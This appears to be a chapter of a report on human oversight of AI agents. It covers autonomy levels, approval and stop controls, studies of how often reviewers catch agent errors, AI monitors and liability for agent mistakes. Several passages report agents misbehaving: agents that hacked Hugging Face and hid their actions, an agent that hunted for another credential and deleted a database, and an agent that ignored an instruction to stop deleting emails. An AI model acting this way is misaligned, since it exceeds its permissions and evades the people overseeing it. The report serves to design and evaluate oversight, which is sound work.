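Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They treat it as a design decision, separate from capability, which is how well the agent performs its tasks. Developers can let a weak agent do a simple job on its own, for example, or require a very capable one to consult someone before every action.

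They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which is close to permission and depends largely on the agent's tools. In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator has low agency, but high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

Two shops could use the same model with the same access to the payment tool, but only one shop's harness might hold every payment until an employee approves it. The agents would then have equal capability and permission but different autonomy. Capability affects how often an agent errs, permission affects how much damage one error can do, and autonomy determines how long an error can continue before a person has a chance to intervene.

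Capability and autonomy are harder to separate in a test. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues rate an agent's impact and oversight by reading the code that runs it. Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how agent and user interact in practice. They propose running the agent without help first, then adding approvals, then advice, and so on until it reaches a required success rate. But an agent may need a person in this test because its code makes it wait or because it can't do the task, so the result still mixes autonomy with capability. For a company that wants to know where its staff can intervene, reading the code is probably the better place to start.

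### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy by the user's remaining role. Their example is an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI, but the roles also fit the refund and the revenue question.

| User's role | Refund | Revenue question | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (level 1) | An employee handles the case and asks the agent to find the order | An analyst does the work and accepts or rejects suggested queries | Runs the whole task |
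| Collaborator (level 2) | The agent checks the order while the employee judges photos of the damage | The agent and the analyst each examine some of the regions | Can edit the plan and take over any part |
| Consultant (level 3) | The agent handles the case and asks how to read an unclear rule | The agent leads and asks which "revenue" the manager means | Can give feedback, request changes and pause the agent |
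| Approver (level 4) | The agent prepares the refund and waits for a yes or no | The agent asks only for a missing login or permission to run a costly query | Can approve, reject or remove an obstacle |
| Observer (level 5) | The agent pays and replies without asking | The agent delivers a finished report | Can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch |

The shop is an observer if the refund agent from the first section pays by itself, and an approver if the harness holds the payment until the shop approves it. One agent can also work at several levels. For example, a shop might approve refunds above $100 and only observe the rest. The revenue agent is at level 3 if it confirms the definition of revenue with the manager, and at level 5 if the manager hears nothing until the report arrives.

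These roles are hard to apply to the refund because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which in customer service is the customer. If the agent asks "Shall I send $80 to your card?" and the customer agrees, the agent is at level 4 from the customer's point of view. But the shop has approved nothing, and a customer who is owed $40 has little reason to object. A company should therefore count only the points where one of its own people has control.

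### Levels for data agents

*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different scale, modelled on the standard levels for self-driving cars. At L0, people do all the work. An L1 agent suggests queries that people run and check, and an L2 agent runs queries itself and adapts to the results, but within a workflow that people designed. An L3 agent designs the workflow under supervision. An L4 agent works unsupervised and, without being asked, looks for problems worth investigating. An L5 agent invents new methods of analysis.

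Rakuten's platform, which runs five agents in a fixed order, fits L2. An agent that planned the whole revenue analysis and revised the plan as results came in would be at L3 if someone supervised it. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) specifies that people at L3 review plans and outcomes. It calls the research systems of early 2026 "Proto-L3" because they typically worked in restricted settings with selected tools and data.

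The scale covers only data work, but by analogy the refund agent is at L2, since the shop designed its sequence of steps. It would stay at L2 even if nobody approved its payments, though it would then be at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Zhu and colleagues' levels depend mainly on who designs and directs the work, but the top level also requires the ability to invent new methods. A company can use their scale to compare products, but not to find out whether anyone can stop a payment.

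The two scales also use the same numbers for different arrangements. At level 4 of one, a person approves consequential actions, while at L4 of the other, nobody supervises. Role names vary too. In an older scale by Morris and colleagues, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the "consultant" is the AI, which acts only when a person calls on it. A buyer told that a product has "level 4 autonomy" should ask which actions need a person's approval.

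### Kinds of oversight point

Oversight points differ in what the person sees and what they can still change.

| Kind | What the person sees | What they can still change | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a plan | The intended steps, definitions and sources | The whole task | A few minutes per task and a delay at the start |
| Approval of an action | One proposed action, such as a refund of $80 on a certain order | That action and what follows | A decision and a wait for every action |
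| Escalation by the agent | A question or an unresolved case, as the agent presents it | The answer and what follows | Somebody has to be available whenever the agent asks |
| Live monitoring with a stop control | The steps as they happen | The steps that remain | Continuous attention |
| Review afterwards | The result and the full trace | Later runs, and anything still reversible | Time for each case reviewed, but no delay |

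As a run proceeds, people can learn more about it but have less chance to change the outcome. A person who approves the plan for the revenue question can easily correct the definition of revenue. They can't see that the agent will later count an order twice because it went out in two parcels, since the agent hasn't written any queries yet. The reviewer at the end can find that mistake in the trace, but the manager may already have acted on the report.

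The software decides when an action needs approval, but the agent decides when to escalate. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. A harness that holds every call to the payment tool for approval works even if the agent doesn't recognise that a payment is consequential. Escalation can cover situations nobody wrote a rule for, but only if the agent notices them.

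### Hard cases

Suppose an employee receives a message that an $80 refund will go out in ten seconds unless they click "stop". This is an oversight point only if:

time to notice + time to judge + time to act ≤ 10 seconds

An employee who is watching the screen might take two seconds to notice the message, six to compare the refund with the order and one to click. An employee on the telephone will miss it. With 1,000 refunds spread over an eight-hour day, a message arrives every 29 seconds, so somebody has to do nothing but check them. At night, nobody is there to stop a refund in time. If each refund required approval before it was paid, an employee's absence would cause a delay instead of a loss.

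A notice sent after a payment is an oversight point for that payment only if the money has not yet gone. For example, if the payment provider sends its transfers at midnight and the notice arrives at five in the afternoon, an employee can still cancel. A notice that arrives too late to stop one payment can still be an oversight point for later ones. It may show that the agent has misread a rule, which the shop can then correct before the next customer writes.

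An approval screen that shows only "Allow tool call 14?" is not an oversight point, because the employee can block the action but can't tell what it is. A dashboard that shows the agent's actions but has no controls isn't one either. An "always allow" button removes later oversight points, because the employee approves future actions before anyone has seen them. Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI system, but a model that approves actions is an automatic check of the kind described in the section on catching errors, and it gives no person a chance to step in.

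### Stop controls

A stop control prevents further steps but doesn't undo completed ones. Its value depends on how fast the damage grows. One coding agent reportedly spent 103 seconds deleting files, and a person who stopped it within ten seconds would have saved about nine-tenths of them. At PocketOS, a single command deleted the whole database, so nobody could have stopped it halfway.

The control for stopping an agent has to work outside the model, because the agent may not obey a message telling it to stop. The harness can refuse further tool calls, and the company can withdraw the agent's credentials. The stop must also cover queued jobs and any other agents the agent has started.

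Stopping an agent at the wrong moment can cause a new error. If an employee halts the refund after the payment but before the agent updates the order, the customer has the money but the record shows no refund. The next agent to open the file may pay again. The harness should record which steps the agent completed and, where possible, treat the payment and the update as one action.

People also need a reliable record of an agent's actions to know when to stop it. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 at times tried to hide what they had done. The harness should write the record somewhere the agent can't edit it.

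Developers can also train models to accept being stopped. Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to Reuters, the draft would require the models never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to count any violation of the code as a failure. By this standard, an agent should leave a task unfinished rather than break the rules to complete it. An agent that behaved this way at PocketOS would have stopped when its credential didn't match, instead of searching for another key.

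Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, reports that Microsoft opened a six-week consultation on the draft code and planned to use a revised version for its models from 2027. The draft is therefore evidence of what one developer intends, but not yet of how its models behave. Training can make a model less likely to resist being stopped, but a company still needs a way to stop the model that works when the training fails. Microsoft lists monitoring, deployment controls and incident response as protections alongside the code.

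### Where to put the points

A simple formula shows where a person's time does most good. Let q be the chance that something is wrong at a given point, c the chance that the person notices, and h the cost of the check. Let L₁ be the loss if the error continues and L₀ the cost of correcting it now. Then:

value of the check = q × c × (L₁ − L₀) − h

A check is worth most where L₁ is much larger than L₀ or where q is high. Three rules for placing oversight points follow.

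The best time for a person to check an irreversible action, such as a refund, is just before it happens, when the agent has gathered all its evidence and the money hasn't been sent. Suppose 1% of proposed refunds are wrong, an employee notices 80% of the wrong ones, and a check takes one minute at $30 an hour, or $0.50. If a wrong refund loses its full amount and stopping it costs nothing, checks save more than they cost, on average, for refunds above $62.50. Checking labels in the order record isn't worthwhile if a wrong one costs $1 to fix.

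The formula gives only an average, which can mislead when one loss would bankrupt the company, as the previous section showed. If one deletion command in 10,000 would hit a live database worth $2 million, each check is worth about $160. A firm that couldn't survive the loss should have a person review every such command, even if each check costs more than that.

**A person can check results that many later steps reuse.** Suppose the table behind the revenue analysis has a 5% chance of being wrong. If no one notices the mistake until the report is finished, an analyst spends four hours at $60 an hour redoing the work. A five-minute check right after the table is made costs $5 and, with the same 80% chance of catching the mistake, saves $9.60 on average. The gain is larger if the manager would otherwise act on the wrong report.

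The agent also reuses its interpretation of a new returns rule, though across many runs. A person can approve that interpretation once, with a few sample cases, before the agent applies it to hundreds of customers.

**People can step in where the agent is uncertain.** If 10% of a certain kind of refund are wrong instead of 1%, checking them pays for itself on refunds above $6.25. Those cases are hard to find because most agents' stated confidence is a poor guide to which of their answers are right.

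Escalation seems to improve with the model in at least one setting. In Thumbtack's finance tests, the score for appropriate escalation rose from 29% with the Fast configuration to 93% with Reasoning. Kolli and colleagues also suggest sending a question to human review if repeated runs interpret it differently, which doesn't depend on the agent's self-assessment. But Reasoning's interpretations varied so often that analysts would have had to review 82% of the questions. A company could reduce that number by reviewing only questions where the final figures disagree, but it would miss cases where the runs agree on a wrong figure.

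### A thousand refunds a day

Consider a larger shop whose agent carries out 1,000 refund runs a day, each taking 20 steps and ending in a payment. The 50 largest payments average $400 and the other 950 average $20. Suppose again that 1% of payments are wrong, whatever their size, and that each check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors.

| People approve | Decisions per day | Staff cost per day | Expected loss that remains | Steps nobody approves |
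|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | $0 | $390 | 20,000 |
| The largest 5% of payments | 50 | $25 | $230 | 19,950, including 950 payments |
| Every payment | 1,000 | $500 | $78 | 19,000 |
| Every step | 20,000 | $10,000 | $78 or less | None |

Approving every step would take about 42 full-time employees and cost over 25 times the loss it could prevent. Approvers could also miss earlier mistakes, because someone who sees only step 14 can't tell that the agent opened the wrong order at step 3.

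Having a person approve every payment costs $500 and prevents $312 of losses, so it loses money in this example. It also misses errors that don't pass through the payment tool. For instance, the agent may disclose another customer's address or fail to update the record afterwards. In a real shop, the agent would also refuse some customers who deserve a refund, and the approver would never see those cases.

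Approving the largest 5% is the best of these choices on cost. Fifty decisions cover just over half the money and prevent $160 of expected losses for $25. But this approach misses mistakes that repeat below the threshold. If the agent misreads a rule and wrongly pays hundreds of customers $20 each, no person reviews any of those payments. A fraudster who learns the threshold can also stay below it.

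The shop can reduce this gap by reviewing a random 50 of the 950 smaller payments after they go out, for another $25 a day. If a misread rule affects 100 of them, the sample is almost certain to include at least one. If it affects ten a day, the chance of finding one is about 42% on any one day and 98% within a week, by which time the shop has lost at most $1,400. The shop can then correct the rule, although the review comes too late to stop the payments it finds. The shop could sample refusals in the same way to find customers the agent wrongly turned away.

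### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most detailed usage data. The company examined its coding agent, Claude Code, and nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers built on its models. It used Claude to classify the records.

Most uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that trust, more ambitious tasks and product changes also contributed, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

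Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The figures on automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from the others at the start. The interruptions also do not show that people were catching dangerous mistakes. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32%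 of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

The agent stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the easiest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Other reasons included clarifying a vague request (13%) and getting approval before acting (11%). Anthropic cautions that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

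Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. In a later Anthropic analysis of about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week. At that volume, approving every action would take up much of a person's working week.

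About 73% of tool calls from customers' agents appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. "Involved in some way" is a looser test than an oversight point, although some customers may also have reviews that Anthropic can't see.

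Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, but nearly half of all calls came from software engineering, while customer service and business intelligence each accounted for a few per cent at most. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible. By that standard, each of the shop's 20-step refunds includes at least two irreversible steps, the payment and the reply, which make up 10% of the total.

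## Whether human checks catch the errors

Many companies count on people to catch the mistakes that software misses. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, 74% of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey relied mainly on human evaluation. The argument for doing so is short: if a person has to approve every consequential action, a wrong one can go ahead only with that person's consent. But this makes the agent safe only if, for each error, the reviewer:

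1. sees the facts that reveal it;
2. knows enough to judge them;
3. has the time to do so;
4. is willing to refuse;
5. can still stop the action.

A reviewer's catch rate is the chance that all five conditions hold for the same error. If each condition holds 90% of the time when the earlier ones do, the reviewer catches 59% of errors. To catch 80%, the rate assumed in the last section's calculations, each would have to hold about 96% of the time.

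Researchers who study how people work with machines knew of this problem long before language models. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest job, watching for the unexpected, while eroding the skill they need for it. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey explained complacency and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough) as effects of how people divide their attention. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) draws on both works to argue that a person in the loop may not rescue a failing AI system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias leads people both to follow a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems the system fails to flag.

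### What the reviewer sees

An approval request usually shows only the next action, which may be wrong because of something that happened several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing in the request reveals the violation.

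Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which the user's original instructions had forbidden. The volunteers were split into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different display.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s | 27 |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 s | 32 |
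| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s | 44 |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 s | 43 |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more facts, which more than doubled the time per decision. The gain from stating the consequence is uncertain, with a plausible range from 20 percentage points better to 4 points worse. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each of the last two displays. The volunteers also had more reason to stay alert than most employees do, because half the requests they saw were bad.

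People can miss an error in a complete log because the log is long. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use a web agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six users noticed, although they could read the agent's steps and see its screenshots.

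### Whether the reviewer can judge it

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants supervised a coding agent with nothing hidden from them. All had at least basic Python programming skills. In a third of the tasks, the agent's program had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement. For example, one program was supposed to total a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds.

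Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases, but often it was the wrong check. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge could expose the refund error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the balance should then be zero. Tests of this kind produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases, and in five of those the participant misread the result.

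Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A company should therefore probably choose reviewers who know refunds or databases well over those who are only fluent with AI tools. The share of participants who resolved a given defect ranged from 8% to 75%, so the 39% average is specific to this set of defects.

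*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some working developers took a similar shortcut by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct.

In *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026), a person reviewing two analytics agents approved nine wrong answers that automatic evaluators later flagged. Five contained SQL errors. In the other four, the agent had calculated a measure of forecast quality correctly but read it the wrong way round, calling a biased forecast "well-calibrated". The reviewer didn't know the measure and accepted the agent's reading.

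Checking a query may be less accurate than writing one. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 12 database questions to 20 people who knew SQL. Half wrote the queries by hand and got 64% right. The others received queries from GPT-4o, which they could inspect and edit, and got 46% right while working 31% faster. With ten people in each group, the gap could be due to chance, and excluding one session with repeated timeouts shrinks it to 14 points. Newer models would also write better queries. Still, most of the wrong answers were silent errors, and people did not reliably catch them even when they could read the SQL.

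An expert review that finds no mistakes does not prove that the conclusion is right. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing personas analysed the same data and reached opposite conclusions. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and found analyses on both sides free of major methodological errors. Similarly, one agent could attribute falling revenue to a price rise and another to lost wholesale customers, and a manager who reviewed only one report might see nothing wrong with it.

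### Review capacity

Time limits weaken review even when no agent is involved. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues studied debt cases in Los Angeles in which the debtor never responded. Court attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. Law students trained for the study needed 14 minutes. The study's audit of 188 court-approved cases found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% had awards that were too high, and 32% needed corrections before approval.

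Agents make the shortage worse by producing more to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered them in June 2025 to double their output. They reached the target ten months later. By then the company's total volume of proposed code changes had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

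People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. If these shares and the growth in volume are measured from the same baseline, about nine times as many changes went through without human review.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Much of the old review may have been unnecessary, or the automatic reviewers may have replaced it well. But the reversal rate misses many defects, including those nobody has discovered yet. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may skip human review.

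### What approval rates show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes careless approvals to approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

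A high approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 at random has the same approval rate but stops only about one dangerous request. The company has to know which requests were dangerous to tell the two reviewers apart, and the simplest way to know is to plant some.

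Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous request during a coding session. Partway through the session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never have run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, though people who got through that many requests may have been quicker to approve them from the start.

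Anthropic published this result to support replacing human approval with its own automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, with no project of their own at risk. But even if people caught such commands four times as often in their own work, they would still miss almost half of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users must reject plans because they prefer another approach, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with its separate commands.

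Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who don't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action individually took about eight seconds per action and allowed 40% of those that went beyond the request. Some of these approvals were sensible, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people allowed. Only a fifth allowed a public post revealing that the user was travelling, but about a third let the assistant read private messages or bank transactions that the task didn't require.

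Refusing can also mean extra work for the reviewer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when a correction took more effort. By the same logic, an employee who has to handle every refused refund by hand has a reason to approve refunds.

### Two wrong payments a day

Suppose a refund agent refers 50 payments a day to an employee, and two of them are wrong. For the table, suppose also that the employee never refuses a correct payment.

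| Catch rate | Wrong payments let through in ten days | Share of payments approved |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 96.2% |
| 50% | 10 | 98.0% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 17 | 99.5% |

If each payment is $400, the first employee lets through an average of $40 a day in wrong payments and the second lets through $400. Their approval rates differ by less than two percentage points, so a manager who looked only at those rates could easily conclude that both were doing the job well, especially as nobody counts the missed errors until customers or accountants find them.

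Planting twenty errors would distinguish an employee who catches 95% of errors from one who catches 50%. The first has a 98% chance of stopping at least 17 of them, while the second has about one chance in 800. The payment tool must block the planted payments whatever the employee decides, and the errors should resemble those the agent really makes. If every test payment goes to an obviously false name, a good score is little evidence that the employee would notice when the agent misreads the return rules. The method also works for reports. For *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers inserted 36 errors into a paper written by an agent and gave it to machine-learning specialists to review.

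Testing reviewers may also make them more careful, but perhaps not for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the speed of the decline is uncertain.

### When the reviewer steps in too late

A reviewer who notices an error may no longer be able to stop it. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

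In customer service, the damage can build up before a person takes over from the agent. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed a field experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024. Of 647 service workers, 302 supervised an agent that answered standard requests, while the rest handled every chat themselves. The agent made chats shorter and hardly changed how often customers came back with the same problem, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the chats it was allowed to handle.

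When the software referred a chat because the agent could not handle the problem, the worker who took over preserved the quality of service. Takeovers worked less well when the software referred a chat because the customer was already upset, and workers sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Workers preserved quality better when they stepped in on their own judgement, before the customer became frustrated.

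The 2024 agent was much weaker than current ones, but the timing problem doesn't depend on the model. A shop that refers a chat to a person after two failed attempts to find the order will probably keep more customers than one that waits for an angry message.

### Making human checks more useful

Supporters of human oversight can accept all these failures and reply that companies ask people to check too many things with too little help. Reviewing fewer requests is one remedy, but they have to be chosen well. At the speeds Hossain and colleagues measured, a reviewer could judge about 55 requests in 15 minutes with only a short description, or 27 with the consequence stated. If 4% of all requests are wrong and the reviewer picks at random, the quick method catches about 1.0 errors and the slow one 0.8. The slower method catches more only if about 5% or more of the requests selected for it are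 wrong.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39% of its cases, while the other needed 30%, presumably because it was better at identifying doubtful cases.

Reducing the number of approval requests does not necessarily make people review them more carefully. A second group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which cut the average number of requests from 18 to 11. But participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. The groups were not fully randomised, and the reason for the higher approval rate is unclear. Choosing "never" for actions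 that no task should require would at least have blocked them without relying on a hurried reviewer.

Showing evidence beside each claim helped reviewers in the Los Angeles study. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that gives a recommendation on each legal requirement and highlights the passage in the court file that supports it. The 66 law students in their experiment were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster with the assistant than without it. The gains were largest where reviewers would otherwise have had to search long documents.

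Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. Their new display listed each requirement of the task and each assumption the agent had made, with links to the relevant steps. Twelve people each judged eight results, four of them with the new display. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each display. They caught errors somewhat faster with the new display, but when they missed an error, their average confidence was higher with it, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

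The difference most likely comes from the source of the evidence. The court assistant pointed to documents that existed before it started work. The web agent's display relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. For a refund, the screen should therefore show the order record and the text of the rule directly from the shop's systems, as well as any summary by the agent.

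Independent recomputation goes further, because the reviewer works out the answer before seeing the agent's. An analyst who calculates last quarter's revenue from the manager's question can expose a wrong table that looks reasonable in the agent's query. This is expensive, and the analyst makes mistakes too. Suppose the agent is right on 90% of questions and the analyst on 64%, the rate for handwritten queries in Ipeirotis and Zheng's experiment. If their errors are independent and their wrong answers never match, every error by the agent produces a disagreement. But on another 32% of all questions, they disagree because the analyst is wrong and the agent is right. Recomputation is therefore best kept for a few figures that much else depends on.

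The cheapest additional reviewer is another AI system. If a person catches a share h of errors and an AI monitor a share a, and their misses are independent, together they catch:

1 − (1 − h) × (1 − a)

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who catches 80% of errors and a monitor that catches 60%. Together they catch 92%, if the errors each one misses are independent. Some evidence suggests that people and AI systems notice different things. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI agents and graduate students reviewed the same 72 data-analysis projects and found largely different problems.

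The overlap was much greater in Anthropic's test, where the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, compared with about 16 expected if their errors were independent of the check's. Adding human approval would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped by just over half a percentage point. The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same test.

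AI monitors also miss things, so no company should treat one as a guarantee. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automatic check by default instead of asking the user to approve each action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Such changes are rare enough for a reviewer to spend several minutes on each. The testers had dozens of routine requests to get through and little reason to spend that long on any of them.

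## Who answers for what an agent does

When an error gets past every check, someone has to correct it and someone has to pay for it. These may be different people, and neither is necessarily the one who made the mistake. The word "responsible" has four separate meanings here.

A party causes a loss if the loss would not have happened without something it did or failed to do. It is legally liable if a court can order it to pay. An employee is accountable if they must explain the outcome to their company and have the authority to change how the agent works. A party bears the cost if it has still lost money after everyone has settled their claims.

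Suppose a shop buys a refund agent from a software vendor, and the vendor runs it on another developer's model. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, or 60 for members. The agent tells 500 non-members that they have 60 days. They return their purchases late, and the shop honours the promise, which costs it $40,000. The model got the rule wrong, the vendor's harness had shortened the policy text before passing it to the model, and nobody at the shop had tested the most obvious question about returns.

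| | Model developer | Software vendor | Shop | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped to cause the loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Liable to the customers | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probably | No |
| Accountable inside the shop | – | – | Head of customer service | – |
| Bears the cost | $0 | $12,000 | $10,000 | $18,000 |

The last row assumes that the vendor's contract limits compensation to one year's fees, $12,000, and that the insurer pays the rest above a $10,000 deductible. The developer pays nothing, although its model misread the rule.

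The table has no column for the agent because an agent owns nothing and no court can order it to pay. Under American law, an AI wallet may be able to send a payment but cannot be legally responsible for it, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026).

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada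 refused, though one of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

1. **A duty of care.** Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer, so it had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate.
2. **A misleading statement.** The chatbot contradicted the airline's own policy page.
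3. **Negligence.** Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It argued that the right information was elsewhere on the site, but did not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.
4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.
5. **Damage.** Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. The reduced tickets would have cost C$979.48, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

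Air Canada also argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers paraphrased this as a claim that the chatbot was in effect "a separate legal entity", though the decision does not record the airline using that phrase. He called the argument remarkable and said a chatbot is just part of the company's website, so it makes no difference whether a statement comes from a chatbot or a fixed page.

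### What the ruling leaves open

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and neither side had a lawyer; an employee represented the airline. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used it before ChatGPT was released, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat a modern agent. A better-prepared company might also rely on its contract, which Air Canada tried to do without giving the tribunal the relevant terms.

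More importantly, the claim was about a statement, but an agent can cause losses without misleading anyone. If it pays a customer $800 instead of $80, the shop loses money, and the legal issue is whether the shop can get it back. If it sends one customer's address to another, nobody has relied on anything it wrote. If it agrees to sell an $80 kettle for $1, the customer may argue that the sale is binding, and that claim could be worth $79 even if the customer lost nothing by believing the agent.

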